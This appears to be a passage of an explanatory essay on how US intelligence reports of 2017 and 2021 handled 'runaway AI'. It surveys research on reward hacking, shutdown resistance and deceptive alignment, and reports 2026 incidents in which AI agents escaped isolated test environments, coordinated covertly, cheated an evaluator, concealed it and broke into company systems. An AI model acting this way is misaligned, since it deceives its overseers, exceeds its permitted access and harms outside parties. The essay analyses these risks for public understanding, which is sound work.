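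One page after the sentence on existential risk, the NIC wrote that without regulatory standards AI was "likely to be inherently dangerous to humans", "even if less capable than human intellect". US intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The NIC didn't say what the danger was. In the next sentence it warned that without standards, robots from different makers might not work together, so it may have had fairly conventional product rules in mind.

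AI contributes to a catastrophe in Orbits, the 2017 scenario about rival spheres of influence. India and Pakistan abandon a water treaty, bombs go off in New Delhi, and both countries mobilize. After several days of cyberattacks, neither side understands what is happening. AI systems advising the commanders mistake signals meant to deter for signs of aggression, and the crisis ends in the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The systems perform their assigned task badly, but commanders could have ignored them or switched them off.

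The main 2017 report also contains six imagined newspaper headlines about future surprises, none of which is about an AI system that its owners can't stop. The headlines describe, among other things, a hacker paralyzing online shopping, assassination attempts with drones, and Bangladesh deciding to cool the climate on its own.

### "Runaway AI" in 2021

In 2021 the National Intelligence Council (NIC) ended its technology chapter with a paragraph on existential risk. It wrote that technology could both create and reduce threats that "could damage life on a global scale", and listed runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as "anthropomorphic risks". The NIC almost certainly meant "anthropogenic", or caused by humans, since "anthropomorphic" means "human-shaped".

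The slip is harmless, but it suggests that nobody who knew the subject well read the paragraph's final text closely. The NIC did not define "runaway," which could mean a system that rapidly improves itself or one that nobody manages to stop. The chapter's chart of AI progress doesn't clarify which meaning was intended.

The NIC called all four risks "low-probability, high-impact events". Some specialists would have disagreed about AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years. His figure for nuclear war was one in a thousand. These are personal judgments, and Ord did not spread the risk evenly over the century. If one does, a 10 percent risk over a hundred years comes to

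1 − 0.9^(20/100) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent over 20 years, which US intelligence analysts would call "remote". The NIC's label was therefore defensible for its own time frame. But a 2 percent chance of a disaster on that scale would still deserve an explanation.

The NIC thought that preparing for such events could give some resilience to "exogenous shocks", meaning shocks from outside. That term fits an asteroid better than runaway AI, which a company or government would have to build. Earlier in the chapter, the NIC had said that countries trying to catch up might have to choose technologies before they fully understood the implications. It mentioned the risks of investing in dead ends and falling hopelessly behind, but didn't consider that developers in a hurry might also build something they could not control.

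### The dangers the NIC explained better

The 2017 and 2021 reports cover several other ways AI could do harm. These harms are easy to confuse with loss of control, partly because the same accident can involve more than one.

| Danger | Report | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2017, 2021 | Someone uses AI to attack, deceive or repress people |
| Bias | 2021 | A system treats some groups unfairly, though nobody intended it |
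| Opaque decisions | 2021 | People can't tell why a system reached its result |
| Manipulated data | 2021 | An opponent feeds a system false data to skew its output |
| Unintended escalation | 2017, 2021 | Machines misread an enemy's signals or leave leaders too little time to think |

In all of these cases, people may notice the problem too late, but they may still be able to correct or stop the system. A bank, for example, can withdraw a biased lending program. Loss of control is different because the system keeps pursuing something its developers did not want and gets around their attempts to intervene.

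Opacity makes such behavior harder to detect, because a system with hidden aims can look the same from outside as one without them.

### How control could fail, in research published by 2021

Researchers had worked out the missing explanation in some detail before the last report appeared. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal, even a trivial one such as making paperclips. The machine would usually achieve more of its goal by staying in operation, keeping that goal unchanged, and acquiring money, computers and other resources. It would therefore have reasons to resist its owners even if nobody had programmed it to dislike people. Bostrom added that such a machine might cooperate while weak and turn against its owners once they could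 no longer stop it.

Critics reasonably objected that Bostrom's argument assumes a machine that pursues one goal consistently over a long time, which nobody had built. Eric Drexler, who also worked at Oxford, argued in 2019 that companies could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from many systems, each with a narrow task and no long-term plans. But the AI agents of 2026 carry out long tasks by themselves, so developers have at least partly moved away from the approach he described.

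A more practical paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, appeared in 2016, before the 2017 report. In it, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley discussed accidents with ordinary machine learning and left superintelligence aside. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess. It might learn to clean, but it could earn the same reward by closing its eyes. They called this reward hacking, meaning that the system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

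OpenAI published a real example in December 2016, a few weeks before the NIC's report came out. Researchers had trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go to a boat that raced well. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but the program still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

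Resistance to being switched off can arise in a similar way. Suppose a system earns a reward R for finishing its task and nothing if someone switches it off first, and that the chance of this is p. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect a reward of (1 − p)R. If it can disable the switch at no cost, it can expect R. The gain is

R − (1 − p)R = pR

which is positive whenever there is any chance that someone will use the switch. The system needs no instinct for survival. As Stuart Russell of Berkeley put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

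Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested a remedy in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A machine that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to let the owner switch it off, because the owner's decision to do so is evidence that carrying on would be a mistake. The remedy weakens as the machine becomes more certain of its goal, or if it has reason to think the owner often makes mistakes.

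Deception also had a small-scale precedent in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgments of short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to have grasped it. This required no intention to deceive, because the training rewarded whatever looked right to the people watching, and appearing to grasp the ball was easier than grasping it.

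*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) described a more worrying possibility. A capable system that has picked up an unwanted goal might understand that it is in training and that its developers will change it if it behaves badly. It could then behave well until training ends in order to keep that goal. This was only a theoretical argument in 2019, so the NIC could reasonably have called it speculative, but a sentence describing it would still have told policymakers more than the word "runaway".

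### What the US government had already written

James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in his February 2016 threat assessment that wider use of AI carried a risk of accidents, and that unexpected behavior by algorithms had already caused large swings in the stock market. He was in charge of the NIC at the time, and it thanked him in the 2017 report.

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It described how a machine might design a more intelligent machine, which would design another, until people could no longer understand or control the result. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because general AI was at least decades away and the best preparation was to work on existing safety problems.

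That was a reasonable position in 2016, and the authors needed only a few paragraphs to present the fear, explain how it might come true, and give their reasons for not acting on it directly. Three months later, the NIC called the risk real but gave readers no way to judge whether it had reached a different conclusion.

In its March 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave more attention to reliability and military use than to AI escaping human control. It did warn that more general AI might arrive in leaps and bring new risks, and it wanted the United States to monitor progress and invest in keeping AI systems in line with human goals and values. The NIC was not unusual among government bodies in writing little about loss of control, but the others did connect the danger to how AI systems behave.

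### Why the passages are so short

One explanation for the brevity is that the NIC said in 2021 it considered these risks improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. This doesn't fully explain it, because the NIC described nuclear war and engineered pandemics the same way. Yet nuclear weapons come up repeatedly in the chapter on international relations, and a table of biotechnology risks mentions both weapons and accidental misuse.

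The reports focus on states and societies, and two of the three uncertainties behind the 2017 scenarios were about relations within and between countries. The third, however, was how well governments would prepare for long-term problems, including "transformative technologies". In the 2021 report's introduction, the National Intelligence Council described global challenges, including disease, climate change and technology disruptions, that often have no "direct human agent or perpetrator". An AI system that acts against its developers' wishes would easily have fitted this category.

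A third possibility is that the NIC heard little about the subject. For the 2017 report, its staff spoke to about 2,500 people around the world. The acknowledgments name many political scientists, diplomats and economists, but no leading AI researcher. They also thank the Oxford Martin School, which then housed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, but it is unknown whether anyone from the institute met the NIC.

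For 2021 this explanation is weaker, because Jason Matheny commented on early drafts. Matheny had worked at Bostrom's institute, and in 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He could have explained to the NIC what runaway AI meant. His influence might even be the reason for the paragraph, but that is a guess.

The subject's reputation probably mattered too, though this is also an inference. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. An intelligence analyst who wrote a page on machines that deceive their makers risked ridicule, and the White House had just advised against letting such fears shape policy. But the NIC discussed brain implants and asteroid mining, so it did not avoid every topic that sounded like science fiction.

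Lack of evidence seems a better explanation than reputation. Before 2021, examples of AI systems evading their designers' intentions came mostly from games and simulations, where any harm was virtual, such as a simulated boat catching fire. The NIC wanted arguments based on data, and it could find plenty on aging and debt but very little on AI systems that resisted correction outside a laboratory.

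### Official statements after ChatGPT

Governments began to discuss loss of control openly in 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models. The signatories warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their behavior hard to predict. This is a fuller explanation than the NIC gave, even though rival powers had to agree on the wording.

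RAND, a US research organization by then led by Matheny, examined the question in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). A 2022 law required the government to assess such risks. The researchers considered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They were at least as concerned that AI would worsen some of the other dangers as that it would cause a disaster by itself. They also considered how people might gradually lose the power to direct their own societies. They expected the risk from AI to increase over the following decade and stressed how uncertain that risk was.

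The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of some 30 countries, contains a fuller account. Its February 2026 edition defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The experts thought the systems of that time could not yet cause this, although they were getting better at some of the relevant skills. Models had also become more likely to recognize when they were being tested. Some of the experts called such scenarios implausible, while others called them likely.

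By early 2026 there was still no consensus on how likely loss of control was. But since 2021 officials had gained a definition of it, a list of the abilities a system would need, and some early evidence about which of those abilities models had.

### The incidents of 2026

Five months after that edition, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations set up in 2025, wrote its first brief about the incident. According to the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the trouble began in May 2026 during cybersecurity training and tests, and no human directed the agents' individual steps. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated with agents in other runs, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an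 evaluator and tried to hide it. By July they had broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face.

METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents that run on the same model tend to behave alike, so this was probably one failure repeated many times rather than a mass uprising. This is still somewhat worrying because companies run very large numbers of identical agents.

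Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from internal environments that should have been secure, and had hacked into companies. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened. In October Anthropic disclosed further cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

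*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of the UN brief, quoted the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. He said researchers had long warned that loss of control required a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system. The NIC could have listed the same conditions in 2021, because each was already in the research literature.

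### Do the incidents point toward catastrophe?

A skeptic can accept all these facts and still doubt that they are much evidence of a threat to human survival. The agents were working on hacking tasks, so their hacking was unsurprising. They got out because the barriers around them were poor, an ordinary security problem with ordinary remedies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation. People also stopped the attack. Trying to learn how a test is scored is far from seeking power, and a break-in at one company is even further from the end of civilization.

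Skeptics had made this case in more general terms before the incident. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that a capable AI system has only as much power to do damage as the access people give it. Organizations can therefore limit the danger with monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shutoffs, as they do with other technologies. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. They wrote that researchers in both fields had relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human motives into behavior that might have simpler causes.

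The warning about anecdotes is a good one. Companies decide which incidents to disclose, and nobody knows how many similar tasks agents completed without trouble, so a count of failures is little help in estimating how common they are.

The objection that the agents were only pursuing a better score is weaker. It describes the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues warned about in 2016. Neither their argument nor Bostrom's requires a machine that seeks power for its own sake. A system pursuing a high score will look for whatever helps it get one, which in this case included other people's computers. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried or why they hid what they had done.

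People's success in stopping the agents of 2026 is also limited evidence that they could stop later ones, because a more capable system might find better loopholes and hide its activity more successfully. Qinghua Lu, an AI engineering expert on the UN panel, thinks developers can learn from how aviation and medicine manage risk, through incident reports, outside scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Unlike aircraft, though, agents can look for gaps in their oversight, and Lu warned that these practices may not be enough for agents that become harder to monitor.

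None of this gives a probability of catastrophe. The UN panel did not offer one either, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. The incidents show that agents outside a simulation can pick up unwanted goals, work around restrictions and conceal what they do, but not that they could keep control of anything important for long once people had noticed.

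Further evidence should help show which reading is right. If weak security was the whole problem, better isolation should end it. If current training methods produce agents that search for ways around restrictions, developers will keep finding attempts even where the barriers hold. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude usually worked around a restriction it had met, which fits the second reading better.
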